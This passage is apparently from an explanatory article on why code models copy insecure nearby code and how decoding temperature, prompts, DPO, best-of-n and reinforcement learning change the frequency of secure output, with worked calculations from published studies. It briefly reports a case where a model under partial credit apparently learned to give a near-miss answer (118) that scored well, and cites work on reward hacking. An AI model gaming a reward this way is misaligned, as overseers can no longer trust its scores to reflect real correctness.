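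To separate imitation from missing information, Yu and colleagues added one insecure example to a prompt that already contained the safeguard. The share of programs that worked but could be exploited rose by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points when they added irrelevant code of the same length. Insecure examples therefore do harm even when the prompt includes the safeguard. In another test, adding security code from an unrelated project raised the share of secure programs by only 0.3 points. This is further evidence against the idea that models switch between writing carefully and carelessly in general, although a model might treat code from another project as someone else's work.

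Agents often do not find the relevant safeguard. Yu and colleagues recorded what agents read and found that the agents saw the safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. In tasks where the project contained an insecure example, they saw one in 43% to 51% of runs. Most of the agents' searches were for functions and file formats, and only 9% used security terms.

One experiment found almost no imitation. *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025) tested six models with either vulnerable or patched versions of 200 functions from real projects, covering 75 types of weakness. The vulnerable versions increased the rate at which models reproduced the vulnerability by 1.0 to 5.5%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A test of this size could easily miss an effect of a few points, such as those that Yu and colleagues measured or Sun and colleagues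 saw in the backend tasks, but it is evidence against effects as large as 35 points being typical. The strongest results come from tasks in which the nearby code does almost the same job as the missing code.

### What temperature can and cannot fix

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate step called decoding turns these probabilities into text. The main setting in decoding is the temperature, T. The decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and near zero the decoder picks it every time.

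The two versions of `find_user` first differ after `name = `, where the unsafe one continues with a quote mark and the safe one with a question mark. If the quote mark has a probability of 80% at temperature T = 1, the model joins strings 94% of the time at T = 0.5 and 99.9% of the time at T = 0.2, the temperature Chen and colleagues used in the test with buggy examples. The safe version drops from one attempt in five to about one in a thousand. Low temperature also magnifies the effect of context. If a neighbouring function lowers the probability of the quote mark from 55% to 45%, the share of joined queries at T = 0.2 falls from 73% to 27%.

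Favouring the most common pattern can also produce output that is better than the training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on online chess games by players below a certain rating. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model that reproduces the mixture of moves in its data can do no better, on average, than the best of those players. At low temperature, however, decoding acts like a majority vote. If weak players make different mistakes, no single mistake gets many votes and the good move wins.

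Models trained on games by chess players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training data, in which the moves played in common positions varied less. They say a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the same does not hold between 1500 and 2000.

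Some mistakes in code are slips, and others are habits. Writing `p1` for `p2` is a slip, and if most programmers get a similar line right, low temperature should help the model get it right too. Joining strings is a habit that many programmers share, and where it is the most common pattern, a model at low temperature uses it almost every time. The "natural" bugs that Al-Kaswan and colleagues described probably behave like habits too, at least in the places where programmers most often make them.

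Low temperature favours whatever is most common in a given context, so another option is to change the context. *StarCoder* (2023), the paper on StarCoder2's predecessor, reports that the model's HumanEval score rose from 33.6% to 40.8% when the prompt began by announcing that the correct implementation would follow. A little of the gain may be due to temperature, which was 0.1 in the prompted run and 0.2 in the paper's standard test. In public code, what follows such an announcement may well be better than the code in an average file, and a model trained on public code may have learned that pattern.

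The same announcement lowered CodeGen-16B-Mono's score from 29.3% to 28.1%. It barely affected StarCoderBase, the model that BigCode trained further on Python to make StarCoder. A phrase can only signal quality to a model if something like it came before good code in training, and users can't easily find out which phrases did. Conditional training avoids this guesswork by deliberately adding labels to the training data.

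## How does preference training make rare good code common?

Unlike temperature and prompts, preference training changes the model itself, including the probabilities it assigns. Suppose a model binds parameters in only 2% of its database lookups, instead of the 20% assumed earlier, and joins strings in the other 98%.

### Turning judgments into rewards

A developer has the model write two versions of `find_user` for the same request, and a judge picks the better one. Judges make mistakes and disagree with each other, so a method that learns from their choices has to treat each choice as a matter of probability. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a number, its reward *r*, and assumes that

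P(judge prefers output 1 to output 2) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

The probability that the judge prefers output 1 depends only on the difference between the two rewards, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds of that preference. If the judge prefers the bound parameter to the joined string 95% of the time, the difference is ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94.

In the older method that Rafailov and colleagues set out to simplify, developers train a reward model on a large set of such choices. The loss for each pair is the negative log of the probability that the reward model assigns to the judge's actual choice, much as in next-token prediction with only two possible tokens. Because the model gives each output a single score, it can't represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and if some judges care about security and others about neatness, the score blends the two.

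### Reward minus a penalty

The obvious next step would be to train the model to earn as much reward as possible. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, explains why this goes wrong even with perfect rewards: the best strategy is to write the highest-scoring output every time and nothing else. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

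average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference model)

The constant β (beta) is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of KL divergence.

For a single request, let π(*y*) be the trained model's probability of writing output *y*, and π₀(*y*) the reference model's. The objective is then

Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

with both sums running over all possible outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the maximum. It differentiates with respect to π(*y*), adding a constant λ to make the probabilities sum to 1, and sets the result to zero:

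*r*(*y*) − β [ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(*y*) gives

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, then, each output has its old probability multiplied by exp(reward / β) and rescaled. Rafailov and colleagues reach the same formula by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the model and this distribution. Since that divergence is zero only when the two are identical, no other distribution does as well.

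Korbak reads the formula as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the updated belief. The calculation has the same form as the earlier one about whether a file's author is careful, but the evidence is the judge's opinion instead of the neighbouring function.

### Raising 2% to 95%

With only two kinds of output, Z cancels and the formula becomes a rule about odds:

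new odds of good code = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

At 2%, the odds of a bound parameter are 1 to 49. At 95% they are 19 to 1, so training has to multiply them by 49 × 19 = 931. That takes a reward gap of ln 931 = 6.84 times β. The KL divergence from the old model to the new one is

0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.02) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.98) = 3.52 nats

If judges prefer the bound parameter 95% of the time, the gap is 2.94 and the outcome depends on β.

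| β | Odds multiplied by | Good code at the optimum | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 28% | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 361 | 88% | 3.08 |
| 0.43 | about 940 | 95% | 3.52 |
| 0.1 | 6 trillion | almost 100% | 3.91 |

In the first row, judges favour the safe version 95% of the time, but the trained model writes it only 28% of the time. At β = 1, raising that rate to 95% would add 2.74 to the average reward (the gap times the 93 percentage points gained), which is less than the penalty of 3.52. At β = 0.43, the penalty would be only 1.51. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, and either setting would make the model usually write the safe version in this example.

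Tests can also supply the reward directly, with 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails. The reward gap is then 1, and reaching 95% requires a β of about 0.15.

### Training on the pairs directly

The formula for the optimum is hard to use as it stands, because Z is a sum over every program the model could possibly write. DPO gets around this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model that would be optimal for it:

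*r*(*y*) = β ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) + β ln Z

Both outputs in a pair answer the same request and so have the same Z, which disappears when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a score that the developer can compute from two models,

*s*(*y*) = β ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

and the DPO loss for one pair is

−ln σ(*s*(better) − *s*(worse))

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. This is the reward model's loss with the language model's own score in place of the reward.

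Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

β × σ(*s*(worse) − *s*(better)) × [∇ ln π(better) − ∇ ln π(worse)]

where ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that would raise a quantity fastest. The bracket raises the log-probability of the better output and lowers that of the worse one. The factor in front of it is a weight, which is large when the model's scores disagree with the judge and small when they already agree.

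The weight also determines where training stops. At the start the two models are identical, so all scores are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Once the scores differ by 2.94, a pair in which the judge chose the bound parameter has a weight of 0.05, and a pair in which the judge chose the joined string has a weight of 0.95. The first kind of pair is 19 times as common, so their opposing effects cancel. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss without this weight on a summarisation task, the model's output became incoherent, in one case repeating the word "when" over and over. Even with the weight, the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, which can grow while the better output's probability falls.

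### Reweighting what is already there

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare any two outputs at the optimum:

ln(π(*y*₁) / π(*y*₂)) = ln(π₀(*y*₁) / π₀(*y*₂)) + (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / β

When the two rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the two outputs keep their original ratio, whatever the penalty strength β. Suppose the 2% of safe lookups consists of 1.9% that repeat the query in every file and 0.1% that call one shared function, which is much easier to maintain. A security test gives both the same reward, so when training raises safe code to 95%, the repeated query rises to 90.25% and the shared function to 4.75%, still 19 to 1. To make the two equally common, the judge would also have to score maintainability and give the shared function an extra reward of 2.94β.

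GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding such a bonus automatically. Their method raises the reward of each output that exceeds a chosen quality threshold by enough to offset its rarity, so that all these outputs end up equally likely. Ordinary training with a small β instead exaggerates slight differences in reward. At β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training.

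The formula also implies that an output with probability zero stays at zero, because zero times any reward is zero. Taken literally, this never applies to a language model. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the last step of the network gives every token a nonzero probability, so every program of finite length has some chance of appearing, however small.

Very small probabilities are still a practical problem. If the model bound parameters in only one in a billion lookups, a gap of 2.94 at β = 0.1 would raise the share to 99.98% at the optimum. But that optimum takes every possible output into account, and a training run can learn only from the outputs it includes. The developer would have to draw about three billion outputs for a 95% chance of seeing even one example to reward.

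### Drawing many samples instead

Best-of-*n* gets better output from a model without training it. The developer draws *n* outputs and keeps the one that a judge scores highest. With a perfect judge, best-of-*n* fails only if all *n* outputs are bad, so for the database lookup the chance of a good result is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That chance is 18% with ten samples, 64% with fifty, and 95% with 149.

If the judge only separates good from bad, and the developer picks at random among programs the judge rates equally, best-of-n produces almost exactly the same mix of code as penalised training that reaches 95%. However, best-of-n requires generating and judging 149 programs for every request, whereas training needs its samples only once. Llama 2's developers combined the two methods by using best-of-n to select outputs and then fine-tuning the model on them.

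Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Researchers often treat this upper bound as the exact value. In the paper's example of two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. For a model that writes good code one time in 50, the formula gives 4.01 nats at 149 samples, but the true figure is 3.52. The true figure can't exceed ln 50 (3.91 nats), the divergence when the model writes good code every time. Comparisons that rely on the formula can therefore overstate how much best-of-n changes the model's output.

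Chen and colleagues used the same idea to measure Codex in 2021, checking its code with HumanEval's tests. Drawing 100 samples per problem instead of one raised the share of problems solved from 28.8% to 70.2%. That share would have been close to 100% if every problem had the same 28.8% chance of success, but success rates varied enormously. The paper shows problems with rates of 0.17 and 0.9 as well as the one with a rate of 0.005. At a rate of 0.17, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 84% of the time, but at 0.005, even a hundred attempts would produce a success only 39% of the time. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how rare good code is on the hardest tasks.

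Most of the gain from repeated sampling came from using tests to choose among the samples. Codex-S, the version fine-tuned on correct functions, solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used tests to choose among 100. When they instead chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. For a smaller Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100, as expected if low temperatures suppress the rare outputs that repeated sampling is meant to find.

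*A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that a later OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, scored 47.0% with one sample and 92.1% with 100. These models are old and the problems are easy by current standards, but the gap shows how many problems a model can solve in repeated attempts even though it usually fails them in a single attempt.

Training can close that gap. Wu and colleagues compared ProRL, a small model trained on verifiable rewards, with the model it started from. With one attempt per question on a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the original model solved 12% of questions and ProRL solved 96%. With 2,048 attempts per question, both solved 100%. The formula predicts this pattern when the original model already produces a small share of correct answers.

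### What the formula leaves out

The optimum assumes that the rewards are known and that the judge is right. In practice, developers must estimate the rewards from a limited number of judgments, and many of those judgments are uninformative because good code is rare. If the model writes the safe lookup 2% of the time, a random pair contains one safe and one unsafe version only 3.9% of the time. Nearly all the other pairs compare two unsafe versions that both join strings.

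Guo, Li and colleagues prove in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) that a prompt can produce only a small DPO update if its outputs seem about equally good. In one experiment, training on the 10% of prompts with the most varied judgments gave better results than training on all of them. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds, in a simplified model of training, that the learning signal is stronger when high-quality outputs appear often among the samples.

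A small sample can also make judges look unanimous when they are not. A thousand random pairs would include about 39 that compare the two versions. Even if judges choose the joined string 5% of the time in the long run, there is a 14% chance that all 39 judgments favour the bound parameter. No finite reward gap then fits best, because a larger gap always makes the data more probable. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the penalty no longer stops the gap from widening at any value of β.

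Optimisation is imperfect too. In theory, repeating the training *k* times, each time with the latest model as the new reference, has the same optimum as training once with β divided by *k*. Two rounds at β = 1 would take the safe lookup from 2% to 28% and then to 88%, as would one round at β = 0.5. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this equivalence and found that it held for the reward model's score, but repeated rounds did significantly better on the true reward that the score was meant to approximate. The result evidently depends on how training proceeds, which the formula for the optimum does not describe.

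Wu and colleagues prove that at the exact optimum for a pass-or-fail reward, the chance of at least one success in any number of attempts cannot fall. They found a clearer departure from this ideal when they compared a later version of ProRL with its starting model, using at least 1,024 attempts per question. The later version gained 48 questions that the starting model had not solved and lost 175 that it had. Some larger models had much smaller losses. One with 7 billion parameters gained five and lost six of the 323 programming problems in LiveCodeBench v5.

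The formula also treats each request separately, but developers can judge outputs for only a small sample of the requests users will make. How much the network improves on other requests depends on what it learns from that sample. Even if training multiplied the odds of good code by 931 for every request, the final probability would depend on the initial one. In a file where an insecure neighbouring function had reduced the probability of the safe lookup to 0.1%, training would raise it to only 48%.

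Tests on summaries suggest that preference training partly carries over to new material. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated the model's summaries above human ones about 61% of the time for Reddit posts and at most 36% of the time for news articles, though the human summaries of news may have been harder to beat.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the test with newer models and measured them before fine-tuning as well. Before fine-tuning, OLMo-3-7B beat the human summaries 42% of the time on Reddit and 39% on news. They then fine-tuned it on Reddit and news examples and applied DPO using judgments of Reddit summaries alone. The figures rose to 88% and 67%. The gain on news was about 60% as large as the gain on Reddit, and some of it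 may have come from the news examples in the first stage. Neither experiment involved code, where the equivalent result would be that training on judgments of database lookups also improved file-path checks and password storage.

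## How rare can good code be before preference training fails to find it?

Preference training must find good code before it can reward it, but there is no single probability below which it fails. In one set of experiments, training succeeded when the model was initially right 3.5% of the time and mostly failed when it was right 0.5% of the time. In another, training raised a model's success rate from zero in thousands of attempts to nearly 100%. The outcome depends partly on the number of attempts and on whether partly correct attempts earn any reward.

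### Coverage

A model's coverage is how much probability it already gives to good outputs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure it by comparing the model with a target, such as a programmer who always writes good code. For an output *y* drawn from the target,

Cov(N) = P(target's probability of *y* / model's probability of *y* ≥ N)

Cov(N) is the share of the target's output that the model produces at least N times less often than the target does, so lower is better, despite the name. Suppose the target always writes the same safe program for each task. The model writes that program 2% of the time on 90% of tasks, which is 50 times less often than the target, and 0.05% of the time on the other 10%, which is 2,000 times less often. Cov(100) is then 10%, because only the second group reaches the threshold of 100.

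The main guarantee applies to best-of-n with a judge whose scores are correct and lie between 0 and 1. If Cov(N) is at most one half and the developer draws at least 2N × ln(1/ε) samples, the average score is at most Cov(N) + ε below the target's. In the example, setting N = 100 and ε = 0.05 requires 600 samples and guarantees a shortfall of at most 15 percentage points. The actual shortfall would be about 7 points, because 600 attempts sometimes succeed even on the harder tasks.

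Good coverage is therefore sufficient for best-of-n, but necessary only in a weaker sense. For any model, target and number of samples *n*, Chen, Huang and colleagues construct a pass-or-fail reward under which best-of-n falls short by at least half of Cov(2*n*). That reward accepts only outputs the model rarely produces. But a real test suite accepts many different programs, so a model that hardly ever writes the target's version may often write another one that passes. They prove neither sufficiency nor necessity for reinforcement learning. They describe some form of coverage as "thought to be necessary" and say that the minimal conditions are unknown.

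Coverage of good code also depends on how common good code was in the training data. If 2% of the data is good, a model that neglects 1% of all the code could be neglecting half of the good code. The theory accounts for this by multiplying the neglected share by 50, which is one divided by 2%.

### Why a lower loss can mean worse coverage

Developers usually judge pre-training by the cross-entropy loss, which averages over all the data, so a model can improve its loss by getting better at common code and worse at rare code. Chen, Huang and colleagues produced this effect in a small model that they trained to find paths through graphs. Each graph had four valid paths, but the training data always showed only one. The path shown followed one rule in 90% of graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. Each graph contained a clue to which rule applied, but the clue was too hard for the model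 to learn. Partway through training, the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well. After that, its fit to the data kept improving, but its coverage fell because it got worse at the rarer kind.

A simplified calculation shows why. If the model can't tell the two kinds of graph apart and gives each rule's path a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 nats. Giving the more common rule's path 90% and the rarer rule's path 10% lowers the loss to its minimum, 0.33 nats. But on a graph of the rarer kind, this change reduces the chance that at least one of eight attempts follows the right rule from 99.6% to 57%.

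The loss can also make a model look worse than it is. The divergence between model and data adds up over the tokens of an output, so it tends to grow with length. When the researchers made the paths longer, the KL divergence grew in proportion while coverage stayed the same. Much of the divergence came from a small class of graphs that the model could not learn at any length. The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, next-token prediction needs less data to achieve good coverage than to achieve low divergence.

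A proposed tournament would replace the loss as the way to choose among saved versions of a model. For each pair of versions, it counts how many held-out documents the second gives at least N times the probability that the first does. It then picks the version whose highest count against any other version is lowest. In the graph experiment, the versions chosen this way did better with repeated attempts than the version with the lowest divergence.

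### When every attempt fails

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training on verifiable rewards, draws several outputs for each prompt and compares each one with its own group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one program in a group of eight passes its tests, that program's advantage is 2.65 and each failing program's is −0.38. Training then makes the passing program more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. The table shows how often a group contains at least one good program.

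| Chance that one attempt is good | Group of 8 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.2% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 14.9% | 72.6% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

A model doesn't have to be especially weak to produce good code only 0.1% of the time. Suppose a web application involves ten security decisions and the model gets each one right half the time. If the decisions are independent, it typically gets five right, but it gets all ten right in only one attempt out of 1,024. Real decisions are correlated, because careful code early in a file makes careful code later more likely, so the true rate could be much higher.

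Larger groups help less than the table suggests because each one uses more attempts. At a rate of 2%, a budget of 512 attempts yields about ten good programs whether the developer divides it into 64 groups of eight or eight groups of 64. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, compared groups of five with groups of 64 on school mathematics. Both group sizes eventually reached about the same accuracy, even when training used only questions that the model had answered correctly in at most eight of 64 attempts. The smaller groups used less computation to reach it.

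Each success also raises the chance of the next, so more groups contain something to learn from. Training can therefore look stuck for a long time and then improve quickly.

### A film quote and a mathematics problem

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied the starting probability of the output they rewarded. They rewarded models for producing one exact film quote about a box of chocolates. Before this, they fine-tuned some models on a set of film lines, 20% of which were the quote, to make it more likely. They trained others to make the quote as unlikely as possible. They did the same with the answer to a problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

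They also compared an essentially pass-or-fail reward with one that gave partial credit. Partial credit depended on how many characters were wrong in the quote, and on which steps of the solution were right in the mathematics problem. The table shows how often models that had neither treatment succeeded.

| Task and model | Before training | After pass-or-fail reward | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
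| Quote, Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Quote, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quote, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quote, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

With the pass-or-fail reward, Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 training steps and then improved rapidly. In Clay and colleagues' results, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 10.0% under the same reward, so "mostly failed" is a fairer description of the training than theirs, "failed entirely".

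These models differ in size as well as starting probability, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. Changing a given model's starting rate isolates this effect better. After fine-tuning had raised Qwen3-1.7B's starting rate to 14%, the same pass-or-fail training took it to 98.7%. Qwen2-1.5B went from 8% to 92.5%. Qwen2-7B had learned the quote easily from a starting rate of 3.5%, but never produced it after the researchers suppressed it.

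A starting rate of 3% or 4% isn't always enough. On the mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started slightly higher than Qwen2-7B did on the quote, but stalled near 10%. Each of its rates comes from only 128 attempts, with five correct answers before training and 13 after. It may have stalled because a correct derivation, like a correct program, can take many forms, and rewarding one may do little for the others, whereas every success on the quote reinforces the same string.

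Partial credit worked well on the mathematics problem, but the researchers had designed it for that problem, knowing the solution. A second language model checked each attempt for five solution steps and gave more credit for later ones. The right answer, 117, earned 1, and 118, which results from counting one solution twice, earned 0.6. The suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer. It may have learned to answer 118.

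The experiments show how success can depend on the starting probability, but they used a film quote and a single mathematics problem, so 3.5% and 0.5% are not thresholds for code such as secure database lookups. Only one string counts as the quote, while a test suite accepts many programs. A developer also can't write a marking scheme by hand for every function that users might request.

### New ability or better selection?

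If training can reward only what a model already produces, it may add no new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current training on verifiable rewards adds none. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models beat their starting models when each had one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

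Two trained code models showed the same pattern. The code results are in one way more convincing than the mathematics results, because a model can guess a number but is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. However, both code models started from versions that were already fine-tuned, while the mathematics models started from base models.

As Yue and colleagues tracked a mathematics training run, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Wu and colleagues similarly found that a later version of ProRL lost more questions than it gained.

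Rafailov and colleagues hoped that preference training would select rare good code, and none of this contradicts that hope. A program that appears once in 256 attempts is not much use to a programmer, and making it routine would be the kind of selection they wanted. The more discouraging result for their purpose is that the selection was far from complete. With each of six training algorithms, the trained model's success rate in one attempt remained more than 40 percentage points below the starting model's success rate in 256 attempts.

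Clay and colleagues say their partial-credit results contradict the claim that training adds nothing new. But a model that produces the quote 0.48% of the time has a 71% chance of producing it at least once in 256 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' measure the model could probably already produce it. Partial credit didn't help when a model had never produced the quote in 10,000 attempts.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned a 2010 puzzle game, Manufactoria, into a small programming language that no model could have seen in training. In one family of problems, the program must accept robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems and solved none. If its chance of success was similar on every problem, these 12,800 failures suggest a success rate below about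 one in 4,000.

Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. The researchers then used this partial credit only as a warm-up before switching to the pass-or-fail reward. The model solved less than 1% of problems for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

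The model may have been assembling pieces that it already had. This result is hard to explain if training only selected complete programs that the model already wrote occasionally. In another experiment, Sun, Cao and colleagues trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It had practised features such as gravity and a moving box only separately, but it learned to combine them and solved 60% to 70% of the problems that required this, up from almost none before training. It still solved almost none of the problems with kinds of motion that needed a different approach. These results are moderately encouraging for security, where many fixes, such as binding a parameter or checking a length, combine familiar pieces.

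Bansal and colleagues attribute the loss of range to what happens before reinforcement learning. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model and saved versions along the way. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a version trained on only 4 billion tokens raised its first-attempt success on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%, and also increased the share of problems it solved within 32 attempts. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still improved first-attempt success but slightly reduced the share solved within 32 attempts.

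The explanation fits Bansal and colleagues' own model better than it fits the results of Yue and colleagues, who found the narrowing in mathematics even without prior fine-tuning. The difference may lie in the number of attempts. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, and a starting model can need more attempts than that to overtake its trained version. Some of their runs on early versions of the model also failed only because of the random seed, and the figures for those versions come from the runs that worked.

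The results may also differ for agents, which act over several turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew. The tasks included DeepCoder-MT, a multi-turn programming task. Yue and colleagues had suggested that interaction over several turns might overcome the limits they found.

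### Where DPO gets stuck

DPO has another problem when good code is rare. Every pair starts with the same loss (0.69) and the same weight, so DPO initially puts no extra emphasis on pairs where the reference model gives the worse output a higher probability.

Suppose the reference model joins strings 98% of the time and binds parameters 2% of the time. To reverse that ranking, training must raise the log of the ratio of binding to joining by 3.89. At β = 0.1, this gives a score difference of 0.39 and lowers the loss only to 0.52. For a long program, the careless version might be e⁴⁰ times as likely as the careful one. Halfway to reversing that ranking, the score difference is 2, the loss is down to 0.13 and the pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. Training can appear nearly finished on this pair while the model is still far more likely to write the careless version.

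*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) found that DPO seldom corrects a ranking that the reference model has wrong. DPO's theoretical optimum does correct it if the judge's preference is strong enough and β is small enough, so the problem lies in how training proceeds. The problem is worst where good code is rarest, because the reference model then favors bad code most strongly.

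DPO can also make the preferred output less likely. Suppose the model joins strings in 90% of lookups, binds parameters (the safe version) in 2% and does something else in 8%. After training, the figures might be 0.1%, 1% and 98.9%. The loss at β = 0.1 has fallen from 0.69 to 0.43 because the safe version is now ten times as likely as the joined one, but the model writes the safe version half as often as before. Razin and colleagues documented such drops in *Unintentional Unalignment*, also from 2024.

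The lost probability may move to other bad code. Clay and colleagues cite work by Ren and Sutherland showing that methods such as DPO, which use a fixed set of examples, tend to concentrate probability on responses that the model already found likely. For a database lookup, that could be the version that deletes the quote marks and then joins strings. If no pair in the dataset includes that version, the loss does not directly penalize it.

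### Demonstrations, partial credit and fresh samples

The most dependable remedy is to show the model good examples before rewarding it. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate on the film quote from 0.48% to 14%, after which an ordinary pass-or-fail reward was enough. On harder competition mathematics, Bansal and colleagues found that training on worked solutions before reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone at every stage of pre-training. Examples from a stronger model can also extend what a model can do. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

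In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on demonstrations lowered scores on six unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning alone hardly changed them. Averaging the two kinds of update at each step avoided this drop. Among the methods that used one worked solution per problem, it also solved the most problems within 32 attempts, though it did worse at the first attempt. Developers can also supply good examples earlier, during pre-training. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich material at that stage increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times as large.

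The evidence on partial credit is mixed. Li and colleagues trained three models on programming problems, using either a pass-or-fail reward or partial credit for the share of tests passed. Partial credit gave no reliable advantage. Qwen3-4B's first-attempt success rate was 44.2% with partial credit and 46.4% with the pass-or-fail reward. For another model, the two rewards led to the same result on 97% of the 3,521 training problems, with 52 solved only under the pass-or-fail reward and 45 only under partial credit. Using partial credit as a warm-up for the first third of training also made little difference.

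A program that passes more tests is not always closer to being correct. Suppose `find_user` has ten tests, nine with plain names and one with O'Reilly. The joined version passes nine and scores 0.9. A version that binds the parameter but misspells the table name fails all ten and scores 0, although fixing that one word would make it correct and safe. Training on this reward would favour the joined version.

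Sun, Cao and colleagues' warm-up may have succeeded because their model initially solved none of the problems and practised on hundreds of closely related ones, so what it learned from one applied to the next. Li and colleagues used a mixed collection that their models could already partly solve. Even within Manufactoria, the warm-up failed on a harder family of problems, where no program passed all its tests. Practice on easier problems worked only if they resembled the target. Training on recognising colour patterns prepared the model for finding a colour sequence, but training on equally difficult problems about reading colours as numbers did not.

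Fresh samples also help because a fixed set of pairs reflects the model as it was before training. If that model bound parameters in only 2% of lookups, few of the pairs compare a safe lookup with an unsafe one. Once training has raised the rate to 28%, 40% of new pairs would. If probability has moved to some other bad output, new samples can include that output, and the judge can mark it down. GRPO gets these benefits automatically because it draws new outputs as the model changes. Qwen2-7B's climb from 3.5% to 99.9% on the film quote depended on rewarding successes that became more common during training.

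Fresh samples help little while the model still produces nothing good, but a developer can try to make them more varied. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) tested a method that uses a model's internal representations to seek out novel outputs. It did better than random sampling for most combinations of model and task. A developer can also reuse the few successes that do occur. When Sun, Cao and colleagues added up to three earlier successful answers to later groups for the same problem, the sudden improvement came sooner, but the model then took longer to reach its final level.

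## What has training on preferences and rewards done for code quality and security?

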